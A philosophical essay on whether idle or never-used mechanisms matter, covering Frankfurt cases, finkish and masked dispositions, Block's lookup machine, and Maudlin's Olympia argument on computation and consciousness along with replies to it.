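In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not interfere. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will make Jones decide for it by a threat, hypnosis or direct control of his nerves. Jones decides on the act for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place. In a later version by John Martin Fischer, Black controls a device in Jones's brain, and the act is a vote for the Republican candidate.

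| Jones's own inclination | With the device | Without the device |
|---|---|---|
| Republican, as in the story | He votes Republican for his own reasons | He votes Republican for his own reasons |
| Democrat | The device makes him vote Republican | He votes Democrat for his own reasons |

The device changes only the case in the second row, which never occurs. It takes away Jones's alternative but doesn't affect the causes of his vote. Frankfurt concludes that we could remove the device without changing what Jones did or why he did it, so its presence can't excuse him.

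Two other cases in the same paper show more clearly how much the actual causes matter. In each, a man decides to do something, and then someone threatens him with a harsh penalty unless he does it. One man panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone. The other acts on his earlier decision, though he would have given in to the threat if he had not already decided. Frankfurt holds only the second man responsible for the act. Yet either the decision or the threat alone would presumably have led each man to act, so the two differ only in which one actually did.

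The main objection concerns the sign that determines whether the device intervenes. Frankfurt suggests that Black could watch for a twitch in Jones's face that has always come before one decision and never before the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) sets out a dilemma that Robert Kane, David Widerker and others raised about such signs. If the sign guarantees the decision, the decision was settled before Jones made it, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided the other way after the device stayed idle, so he had an alternative.

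Derk Pereboom replies with a case that has no such sign. Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him, and even then he might go ahead. A device will force him to cheat if such a reason occurs to him, but none does, and he cheats on his own. Joe could not have decided to be honest, because the necessary thought would have set off the device. But nothing settled his decision in advance, since the thought could have come at any moment. His one alternative was to have that thought.

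Fischer has a simpler reply, which matters more for the question of idle parts. If the sign does settle Jones's decision, and he is therefore not responsible, then whatever settled the decision excuses him. The device still does not, because it never affected him.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer argues only that Frankfurt's cases separate responsibility from control, not that responsibility is compatible with determinism. If determinism is true, the causes that leave people no alternative also produce their acts, whereas Black's device removes the alternative but plays no part in producing the act.

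### Finks, masks and antidotes

Idle devices cause a similar problem for dispositions, such as being fragile or poisonous. A glass can be fragile for years without breaking, so its fragility seems to consist in what would happen if something hit it. According to the simple conditional analysis, an object is disposed to give response R to stimulus S if and only if it would give R if it underwent S.

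C. B. Martin refuted the analysis with a device he called an electro-fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to pass a current to any conductor that touches it. The electro-fink detects a touch and immediately cuts the power, so the wire is live but would not pass a current. On its other setting, it connects a dead wire to the power at the first touch. Lewis (1997) points out in *Finkish Dispositions* that a device that cuts the power need be no stranger than a fast circuit breaker.

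Lewis adds a more fanciful case, in which a sorcerer is fond of a glass exactly like all the others from the same production line. He does nothing to it, but if anything ever hits it, he will instantly cast a spell that toughens it before it can break. Lewis holds that the glass is still fragile, since the other glasses are fragile and it does not differ from them in itself.

A fink removes a disposition when it is tested. A mask, a term from Mark Johnston, leaves the disposition in place but stops it from having its usual effect. Alexander Bird calls masks antidotes, after antidotes to poison. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk 2010) discusses another of Bird's examples, in which a pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods are in place to absorb the radiation if it rises.

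| Case | Has the disposition? | Would respond if tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Live wire with a device that cuts the power | yes | no |
| Dead wire with a device that connects the power | no | yes |
| Fragile glass with a watching sorcerer | yes | no |
| Uranium pile with boron rods on standby | yes | no |

The simple analysis requires the two answers to match, but they differ in every row. Sungho Choi denies that finks and masks refute the analysis, but most philosophers in this debate accept that they do.

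### Lewis's repair

Lewis keeps the conditional but adds that the object must not lose whatever underlies the disposition. On his account, an object is disposed at time t to give response R to stimulus S if and only if

- it has some intrinsic property B at t, and
- for some later time t′, if it underwent S at t and kept B until t′, then S and its having B would together cause R, and this cause would be complete as far as the object's intrinsic properties are concerned.

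An intrinsic property is one that an object has regardless of its surroundings. For the sorcerer's glass, B is its molecular structure. If something hit the glass and the glass kept that structure for long enough, it would break, so it is fragile. The sorcerer no longer matters, because he could save the glass only by changing B.

Lewis requires B to be intrinsic because of cases like Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother will hurt anyone who bothers him. Lewis wants to say that the dangerous disposition belongs to the brother. He requires the cause to be complete because a glass might have only one of two properties needed for breaking and gain the other as soon as something hit it. That glass would break, partly because of the property it already had, but it isn't fragile yet. Lewis also explains that the definition can't hold everything about the glass fixed, because a glass that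 could not bend or vibrate when hit would not break.

Lewis's repair works for finks but not for masks. The uranium keeps its structure while the rods stop the reaction, so his condition is not met even though the pile has the disposition. He suggests describing the stimulus more carefully. A poison, for example, would be something disposed to kill anyone who takes it without its antidote.

Bird (2004) replies in *Antidotes all the way down?* that nobody could list every antidote to every poison, and that a general clause gives the wrong results. Suppose we define a poison as something disposed to kill in the absence of any antidote to any poison. A man takes dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic, and then a cobra bites him. The dimercaprol doesn't help, and he dies. The definition can't explain his death, because he had taken an antidote, though to a different poison.

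### When the idle part belongs to the object

The sorcerer stands outside the glass. Suppose instead that the glass is made of a substance that hardens whenever anything hits it. Cohen and Handfield (2007), in *Finking Frankfurt*, follow Choi in saying that this glass isn't fragile. Lewis would allow it to be disposed both to break and not to break, and Ashwell (2010) also argues that finks and masks can be intrinsic. If Cohen and Handfield are right, an idle mechanism outside an object doesn't affect the object's dispositions, but one inside it can remove a disposition.

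Michael Smith defends the principle of alternative possibilities against Frankfurt's argument by comparing Jones to the sorcerer's glass. He argues that Jones still has the ability to decide otherwise, just as the glass is still fragile, and that the device would only prevent him from using that ability.

Cohen and Handfield accept this for a device that someone else has planted, but not for another of Frankfurt's examples, the willing addict. She takes a drug because she likes it. If she stopped, her addiction would force her to take it, but she never stops for long enough for that to happen. The addiction affects her actions no more than Black's device affects Jones's, and she seems just as responsible as he is. But the addiction is part of her, so on their view it removes her ability to refrain instead of masking it. If Smith says she still has the ability, he has to say the same of an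 unwilling addict who fights the craving and loses, and that addict seems blameless.

The argument depends on which parts belong to a person. In Cohen and Handfield's version of Frankfurt's case, a man has a device in his brain, which they count as external to him. They ask what an exact duplicate of the man would be disposed to do, but the answer depends on whether the duplicate has the device too.

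### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block considers a machine made almost entirely of idle parts. He uses it to argue against a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. A simple program can fool some judges with a few tricks, so Block considers a stricter definition, in which conversational intelligence is the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including ones the judge never makes.

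Block's machine meets this definition by looking up its replies. Its programmers have stored a sensible reply to every remark a judge could make in a conversation of, say, an hour, taking into account everything said before it. If the judge makes ten remarks and chooses each from 1,000 options, the machine needs about 10³⁰ stored replies, and a single conversation uses ten of them. Block's argument requires only that the machine is possible in principle, although nobody could build it. He concludes that it has no intelligence at all.

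Suppose someone deletes every reply except the ten that one conversation will use, and the judge happens to make the remarks that lead to those ten. The reduced machine finds and prints the same replies as the full machine would, by the same steps. Under the definition, the full machine is intelligent and the reduced one is not, although both did the same thing. If Block is right about the full machine, the unused branches add nothing to the intelligence of the used one. They do affect what the machine can do, since the reduced machine could not answer an unexpected remark.

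Block takes the example to show that intelligence depends on the internal processing behind behaviour. He allows that Martians who think very differently from humans could be intelligent. But the example doesn't show that unrealised cases are irrelevant. The machine and a person may give equally sensible replies to every possible remark, but they differ in how their internal states depend on one another. Changing one entry in the machine's table leaves all its other replies the same, whereas if a woman changes her mind about where she left her keys, her answers to many questions change together. A philosopher who thinks that intelligence requires this kind of dependence can agree with Block about the machine and still hold that what would have happened matters.

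### Actual causes or a pattern of dependence

One answer is that what a system is doing depends only on the causes that actually operate in it. The other is that it depends on a wider pattern that includes what the system would have done in cases that never arose. The examples of Jones and the two threatened men support the first answer.

Tim Maudlin, who also devised the Olympia argument about idle machinery and computation, gives another example in *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor* (2004). He imagines a world with Newton's laws of motion, where forces act only between particles less than an angstrom (about the width of an atom) apart. Particle P is at rest and then starts to move, and only particle Q has come that close. We know at once that Q caused the motion. But we don't know what would have happened without Q, because there may be any number of launchers nearby, each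 ready to fire another particle at P if Q had missed.

A defender of counterfactuals can ask what would have happened if Q had missed and no launcher had fired. Maudlin objects that we have to know which things are backups before we can decide to hold them fixed, which already requires causal knowledge. This is a good objection to attempts to define causation entirely in terms of counterfactuals, but it is weaker against definitions such as Halpern's, which start from a complete causal model.

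In Maudlin's second example, by contrast, every counterfactual is known but the causes are in dispute. The world is made of square cells, each either full or empty, and a cell's next state depends on the present state of the 3 × 3 block centred on it. A coin toss has fixed the result for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible blocks. Suppose two blocks differ only in their bottom middle cell, and both lead to a full centre. When that bottom cell is full, the matter in it seems not to be part of the cause, because the centre would have been full without it. But if the laws of this world are 512 separate rules, each about a whole block, then the whole block is the cause, and the block with the bottom cell empty is a kind of backup. Maudlin concludes that causal claims rest on laws, which also determine which counterfactuals are true.

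In a third example, which Maudlin takes from Michael McDermott, someone catches a ball that was flying towards a brick wall with a window behind it. Most people first say that the catch didn't prevent the ball from hitting the window, because the wall would have stopped it. But if a second catcher who never misses stands in place of the wall, the first catcher clearly did prevent it. The counterfactuals are the same in both cases. Maudlin suggests that we think of the wall and window together as a protected window, which the ball never threatened, but don't group a window with a catcher. An idle part can therefore affect a causal judgement when we count it as part of the thing under discussion, as with the glass that hardens itself.

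Unrealised cases still play a role. Maudlin's reasoning about P relies on Newton's first law, which implies that P would have stayed at rest if no force had acted on it. But he rejects the need to know what the launchers would have done.

Dispositions favour the second answer. A fragile glass on a shelf isn't breaking, so no sequence of causes leading to a break could make it fragile. Even Fischer, who bases responsibility on the actual sequence, needs some facts about other cases. He and Mark Ravizza hold that Jones is responsible because his decision came from a process that responds to reasons, meaning it would have led to a different vote if the reasons had been different enough. They ignore the device and ask how Jones's own process would respond, much as Lewis asks what the glass would do if it kept its structure. McHugh (2023), in *Causation and Modality*, combines the two answers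 for causation itself, arguing that a cause must both help produce its effect and make a difference to it.

The first answer is therefore more convincing about why an event happened, and the second about what a thing is able or disposed to do. Like Jones's decision, running a computation happens over a period of time, but on accounts such as Chalmers's it also requires the parts to be disposed to respond correctly in states that never occur.

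## Maudlin's argument: whether idle machinery can decide which computation runs

According to computational theories of mind, a system has a mind because of the program it runs, whatever its materials. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) argues that no such theory can explain conscious experiences such as toothaches. A toothache happens at a particular time, so it presumably depends on what the brain is doing at that time. But which program a machine is running depends partly on how it would respond to other inputs, which can depend on parts that do nothing during the run.

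### Klara computes and Olympia replays

Maudlin begins with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its program is a table that lists, for each combination of internal state and symbol, what to write, where to move and which state to enter next. He calls the machine Klara and imagines it as clockwork. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0.

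A very short program can show how the argument works. Klara keeps a number p, which starts at 0. At each trough, Klara adds the trough's value to p, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and writes the new p into the trough. On the tape (1, 0, 1), p becomes 1, 1 and 0 in turn, so Klara leaves the first trough full, fills the second and empties the third.

Maudlin then asks how little physical activity a machine needs in order to run a program on a given tape. His answer is a second machine, Olympia. For this tape, it would work as follows:

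1. The builder arranges the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them. If Klara would return to a trough, a pipe joins it to a second trough further along, and the two count as one.
2. An arm moves along the row and leaves each trough as Klara would have left it. Here it fills the first two troughs and empties the third, whatever they held before.
3. A copy of Klara stands at each trough, in the state that Klara would have reached there. A block of wood keeps its gears from turning.
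4. Each trough has a float, fixed at the water level that the arm should find there. The arm releases the float as it arrives. If the level is different, the float moves and pulls a chain that removes the block. That copy of Klara then takes over, and the arm stops.

A further copy takes over when the arm reaches the end, so this example needs four copies. On (1, 0, 1), no float moves and the copies stay frozen until the arm has finished. On (1, 1, 1), the second float rises because its trough is full instead of empty. The second copy of Klara, frozen at p = 1, then starts up and completes the run correctly.

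Someone could also disable the copies without touching them, by hanging a thin piece of metal between each copy's gears. If a float removed the wooden block, the gears would jam against the metal, and the arm would keep moving.

| Machine | Result on (1, 0, 1) | Result on (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Klara | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Olympia's arm without the copies | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Olympia with working copies | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
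| Olympia with metal in the copies' gears | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

Maudlin counts Olympia with working copies as running Klara's program. While the arm is moving, its position stands for the state Klara would be in, and on any other tape a copy takes over as soon as the arm would go wrong. Without the copies, the arm doesn't run the program, because it does the same thing on every tape.

### The premises and what follows from them

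The argument needs three premises:

1. Running a program requires the right counterfactuals. A machine runs Klara's program on (1, 0, 1) only if it would also have followed the program on other tapes.
2. Whether a system has an experience during some period depends only on its physical activity in that period.
3. Attaching the copies of Klara gives Olympia the right counterfactuals but doesn't change its physical activity on (1, 0, 1). Hanging metal in their gears takes those counterfactuals away, again without changing the activity.

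We can replace the short program with one that, according to a computational theory, produces a toothache when it runs on a certain tape. The first and third premises imply that Olympia runs this program when its copies work but not when metal hangs in their gears. The second implies that Olympia has a toothache in both cases or in neither. If it has one in neither case, running the program isn't enough for a toothache. If it has one in both, an arm that would make the same movements on any tape has a toothache without performing any interesting computation.

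The premises therefore rule out any theory on which running a suitable program is sufficient for an experience and some non-trivial computation is necessary for one. Maudlin thinks a computational theory needs both claims, so he concludes that running a program is not sufficient for a mind. He allows that it may still be necessary. He also does not claim that minds need living tissue, since nothing in the argument counts against a conscious brain made of silicon or water pipes.

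The second premise is the most controversial. One objection is that a change in the counterfactuals is itself a change in the physical activity. Maudlin answers with a pinball machine in which a ball always starts the same way and follows the same path. Removing a pin that the ball never comes near changes the path it would take from some other starting point, but not its actual motion or the explanation of that motion.

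Maudlin also imagines that the chains between the floats and the blocks slowly rust while Olympia repeats the same run, until they are too weak to remove a block. Nothing else changes at that moment, and no chain has moved on any run. Yet if the toothache depends on the program, it should stop.

Klein (2008) calls the general difficulty the "superfluous structure problem" in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*. As Klein puts it, consciousness depends on activity and computation depends on structure, so it seems that consciousness cannot depend on computation.

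### Two questions about Olympia

Which program Olympia is running is a separate question from whether its experience, if it has any, depends on which program it runs. Maudlin holds that idle machinery helps determine which program runs. He needs the premise about experience only for the second question.

Researchers who study a neural network usually ask only which computation it runs, not whether it has experiences. Take the network y = m + 10r, in which r outputs 0 for inputs from 0 to 5. Deleting r changes what the network would do at input 6, so on a strict view the network no longer runs the same algorithm, even at input 3. Maudlin's argument does not count against that view, because a claim about which algorithm runs at input 3 need not be a claim about experience.

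Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, also separates the two questions. He gives an account of when a physical system runs a program, but calls this the easy half of the story. The harder half is to show that minds arise from the properties that the program captures.

Maudlin tries to extend the argument from experience to intelligence. Intelligence is an ability, so it may well depend on what a system would do. But if running a program makes a system intelligent, using that program to solve a problem should count as solving it intelligently. Olympia would then solve the problem intelligently when its copies work and stupidly when metal jams their gears, although it does the same thing each time. This is less troubling than the toothache case, because we can say that only the machine with working copies has the ability and still deny that the two solutions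 differ in quality, as we can for a lookup machine that has lost the replies it wasn't going to use.

### Whether the tape has to act on the machine

In *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, Barnes (1991) replies that Olympia does not compute while the arm is moving. On this view, a machine computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. When Klara reaches a full trough, the water affects how its gears turn. Olympia's arm moves on the same way whatever the trough contains, unless a float stops it.

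By this standard, Olympia isn't running the program on (1, 0, 1) whether or not the metal is in the gears, so the two runs differ in neither computation nor activity. The reply also explains why Olympia seems like a recording. A calculation determined the arm's movements in advance, but the arm doesn't repeat that calculation.

It is hard to say what makes a cause active. The second trough starts empty and ends full. If it had started full, a copy of Klara would have taken over and left it empty. Its final state therefore depends on its initial state, and by Halpern's definition, its starting empty is an actual cause of its ending full. Barnes has to exclude causes that work by not setting off an alarm. But ordinary computations also depend on inactive parts. In the network that compares pairs of objects, two inactive units represent a match, and the answer depends on their being inactive.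 The two cases may still differ, because later units in that network add the zeros to their totals, while the float only stays where it is.

Klein made another objection to Olympia in 2015. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, reports that Klein classes Olympia as an oracle machine, a machine that gets some results from an outside source instead of computing them. Olympia's source is a stored record of Klara's run. Klein accepts that Olympia computes, but denies that it does so in the way a theory of consciousness would require.

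The difference in design might matter because it affects which interventions are possible. If the program kept two numbers, p and q, an experimenter could change p in Klara without changing q and observe how the rest of the run responded. While Olympia's arm is moving, its position represents both numbers, so the experimenter could not change only one. Olympia would therefore seem to fail Chalmers's requirement that each component of the computation's state have a separate physical part. A builder could restore the right responses by adding sensors that detect the interference and start another copy of Klara in the altered state, but this would require even more idle machinery.

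Both replies depend on Olympia's unusual design. They are much weaker if we leave Olympia out and put a piece of metal in the original Klara, where it would block a gear that turns only on other tapes. On (1, 0, 1), the troughs still act on Klara, and Klara still computes each step. If running the program requires the right response to every tape, the metal stops Klara from running it without changing anything Klara does on this tape. Barnes's condition therefore can't solve the problem unless it at least partly replaces the requirement about other tapes.

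### Running a program on only some inputs

Klein's 2008 reply changes that requirement. He argues that a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them. On his account, whether the system runs the program depends on which dispositions its materials exercise during the run, and this depends entirely on changes in the materials' intrinsic properties. Any structure not involved in these changes is unnecessary.

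Suppose Klara has one set of gears for tapes that begin with 1 and another for tapes that begin with 0. If someone jams the second set, Klara can no longer run the program on (0, 1, 1), but it can still run it on (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). While Klara is running on a tape that begins with 1, the jam limits what else it could do but doesn't change what it is doing. Lewis treats the sorcerer's glass in a similar way.

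This account is consistent with the premise that experience depends only on present activity, but it rejects the claim that an idle part can determine whether the program is running. The computation consists of what the active parts do, so it takes place when they act and can coincide with an experience.

This view still needs a way to distinguish a computation from a recording. If a machine can run a program on only some inputs, perhaps it can run it on only one, and then Olympia's arm might count as running the program on (1, 0, 1). A defender of dispositions can answer that even a severely restricted Klara contains gears that would have turned differently if the trough had been full, even if the machine had then jammed, whereas the arm contains nothing that responds to the water in this way. But there is a series of machines between the two, each with less of the mechanism that reads the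 troughs, and it is hard to say where in the series the computation stops.

### Deleting the branches that a robot never uses

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) uses such a series to argue that unused possibilities can't affect experience. A robot looks at a red square and repeatedly reports its colour. Its program reproduces the detailed organisation of a system that is known to have experiences. Because the robot's input is fixed, the program takes only one path through its many branches. Someone then deletes the unused branches one at a time, until the robot can go through only one sequence of states.

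The robot behaves the same way and goes through the same states throughout. If the unused branches mattered, its experience of red would have to fade or stop at some point, even though it lost only code it wasn't using. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that the first and last robots have the same experience.

Bishop also considers a robot with a damaged camera link, which leaves the image of a red square permanently in its memory. This robot reports red whatever is in front of it. But its program is intact and receives the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same, like a human hallucination of red. He takes this to show that a system can lose its sensitivity to input without losing its experience.

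The final robot only goes through a fixed sequence of states. In the last step, Bishop returns to Putnam's rock and argues that it, like almost any physical system, goes through the same sequence under some labelling of its states. On his argument, if the robot is conscious, the rock is too. He takes this as a reason to reject the view that running a program produces experience.

That step is weaker than the one about deleted branches. Even if unused branches don't matter, the interactions between the robot's parts may matter, and a rock's parts don't interact in the same way. Maudlin suggests that a better theory would consider a system's active causal connections as well as its counterfactuals.

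Bishop's deletions may also alter a mechanism that the robot is using, because they replace each step that responds to the input with a step that always has the same result. A piece of metal that never touches Klara's gears doesn't alter any mechanism in use, so it is a better test of whether unused possibilities matter.

### Accepting that idle parts affect experience

Chalmers keeps the strict requirement, which also covers transitions that don't occur on a particular run. He writes that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does, but would not be a cognitive system. In a note, he acknowledges that Maudlin's argument raises a problem for theories of this kind and says it needs separate treatment.

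In his later reply to Bishop, Chalmers compares an ordinary human, a blind human, and a humanoid preprogrammed to go through a single series of brain states. He thinks the first two are conscious and the third probably is not. The blind person doesn't respond to light, but their thoughts would still respond to one another in different circumstances. The robot with the damaged camera link is like the blind person in this respect, so it doesn't show that all such sensitivity is irrelevant to consciousness.

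Bishop adapted the series of robots from Chalmers's own argument about replacing neurons with silicon chips. In that argument, the person's beliefs stay the same during the replacement, so if their experience faded, they would be badly mistaken about it. Chalmers replies that deleting branches would gradually destroy the robot's beliefs too, so the argument would no longer apply.

If experience requires the right program, as Chalmers suggests, the metal in the gears can affect Olympia's toothache, perhaps gradually. In the short example, Olympia handles all eight possible tapes correctly when every copy works. It handles seven correctly if only the third copy has metal in its gears, six if only the second does, four if only the first does, and one if all of them do. A theory could treat each loss as a small change in the system instead of choosing one moment at which the program stops.

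This makes the view less strange, but it still makes a toothache depend on pieces of metal that never touch anything. Chalmers answers that it is hard to see how any physical property could give rise to experience, and he does not think it would be much harder to accept that some of the relevant properties are dispositions.

Bishop also argues that such a theory is incompatible with physicalism, the view that everything about the mind depends on physical facts. Ron Chrisley rejects this charge in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*. The examples support him, because the two systems in each example differ physically, by a piece of metal, a rusty chain or a deleted branch. A physicalist can say that experience depends on a system's whole physical state, including its idle parts, but must then give up the narrower claim that it depends only on present activity.

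### Replaying a brain's own signals

Other versions of the argument replace Olympia's arm with a recording that controls the original system. Standish describes one by Bruno Marchal, who first published it in 1988. In it, an artificial brain consists of units in a glass plate that signal to one another with light. Someone films the brain in operation, cuts some of the connections, and projects the film onto the plate so that each unit receives the same light as before. The units go through the same states, although many no longer influence one another.

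Standish suggests that the argument fails if quantum mechanics implies that every alternative happens in some branch of the universe, because copies of Klara that are idle in this branch would be active in others. But activity in another branch isn't part of what happens in this one, so accepting this reply means giving up the premise that an experience depends only on the activity of the system that has it.

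In *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* (2013), Michael Muhlestein makes it harder to separate the recording from the computation. He describes a grid of cells, large enough to emulate a human brain, in which each cell turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. Each cell signals that it is on by emitting light. A projector adds light from a recording of the same run, and the cells emit less to compensate.

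Suppose that when a cell is on, it normally emits four times the light its neighbours need to detect it. When the projector is running, the cell and the recording each supply twice the light needed.

| Cell | Without the projector | With a recording of the cell being on |
|---|---|---|
| On | 4, so neighbours register it as on | 2 + 2 = 4, so neighbours register it as on |
| Off | 0, so neighbours register it as off | 0 + 2 = 2, so neighbours register it as on |

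If the run matches the recording, each cell receives the same amount of light with or without the projector. But if a cell had been off when the recording had it on, its neighbours would have registered it as on. The projector thus removes the neighbours' counterfactual dependence on the cell, even though the cell's own light is bright enough for them to register. Muhlestein concludes that a purely computational account of consciousness is unsatisfactory. This case is harder for Barnes to answer than Olympia, because the active cause of a cell's next state comes partly from the computation and partly from the recording.

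Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, simulated a simple computation in an artificial subject's "brain". They recorded each neuron while the subject received a visual stimulus, then replayed the recorded signals into the same neurons. The replay removed the other patterns of activity that might have occurred, even in one special case where the activity developed naturally in response to the stimulus and the replay had no effect on it.

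An activation patch can have the same result. In the network m = ReLU(x), y = m, overwriting m with 3 at x = 3 changes no value in that run. But while the patch is in place, the network would output 3 for every input, so it no longer computes y from x.

Gidon and colleagues argue that this mismatch between activity and computation challenges the view that computation produces consciousness. The simulation shows that activity can stay the same while the counterfactuals change, but it doesn't test whether experience depends on the activity or the counterfactuals. If the replay supplies signals that the neurons would otherwise have sent one another, Barnes can say that the original causes are no longer at work. In the special case they are still at work, and the recording is more like a device that stands ready to interfere. Klein could then hold that the neurons are performing the same computation,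 while Chalmers's requirement implies that they are not.

### Inactive and inactivated neurons

Maudlin raises the same problem for a living brain. He imagines that researchers record every neuron in someone's brain during two periods and find exactly the same activity, even though a connection that played no part in either period broke between them. On the strict view, the person might have been conscious during the first period and not during the second. Maudlin regards this as a reason to reject the view, since neuroscientists would naturally infer that the experience was the same.

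Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, implies the opposite. Under the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts together affect one another in ways that the same parts separately do not. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this. Calculating Φ requires considering what the system would do from every state it could be put in, not only the states it actually enters.

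An inactive neuron can therefore contribute to an experience, because its silence affects what other neurons do next, but an inactivated neuron, which cannot fire at all, contributes nothing. In 2015, Tononi and Christof Koch concluded that a cortex in which almost no neurons were firing could support an experience as long as the neurons were able to fire. In their view, if a drug then prevented them from firing, the experience would disappear, although the recorded activity would be the same.

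Suppose neuron B always copies the state neuron A was in a moment earlier, and A is now silent.

| State in which someone tries to put A | B's next state if A can fire | B's next state if a drug keeps A silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the two attempts are equally likely and A can fire, B will be 0 half the time. Learning that A is silent raises the probability that B will be 0 from 1/2 to 1, so it provides one bit of information. If A can't fire, the probability is 1 from the start, so A's silence adds no information. The full calculation of Φ also takes into account what could have caused the present state and how much the parts' effects on one another depend on their connections.

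Integrated information theory rejects the premise that experience depends only on present activity, but it doesn't save computational theories from Maudlin's argument. Φ depends on how a machine's physical parts affect one another, so two machines can run the same program and have very different values of Φ. Tononi and Koch deny that an ordinary digital computer would be conscious even if it simulated a human brain in detail. In Olympia, the metal could matter only if the idle copies of Klara belonged to the same integrated system as whatever had the toothache.

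Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain, even though it did nothing anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Most people would probably take this as a reason to doubt the theory, but the argument about Olympia also relies on intuitions about unfamiliar machines.

In 2019 Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog argued that integrated information theory is either false or untestable by the usual experiments, in which researchers judge whether a subject is conscious by what it says or does. For any network with feedback loops, someone can build a network without loops that gives the same outputs over a limited time. According to the theory, the network without loops has a Φ of zero, yet both networks would say and do the same things. The theory's defenders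 reply that they can test it on human brains first and then apply it to other systems.

The prediction about inactivated neurons is hard to test even in humans. Suppose a drug disables only neurons that were already silent, and everything else in the brain continues as before. The person's speech depends on that activity, so any report made during that time will be the same, whether or not the experience has changed. If a later report differs, the activity must have changed by then, perhaps because the person needed one of the disabled neurons to answer. A strict computational theory is hard to test for the same reason when the change is a broken connection or a piece of metal in Klara's gears. An unchanged report doesn't support Maudlin's side either, since both sides predict it.
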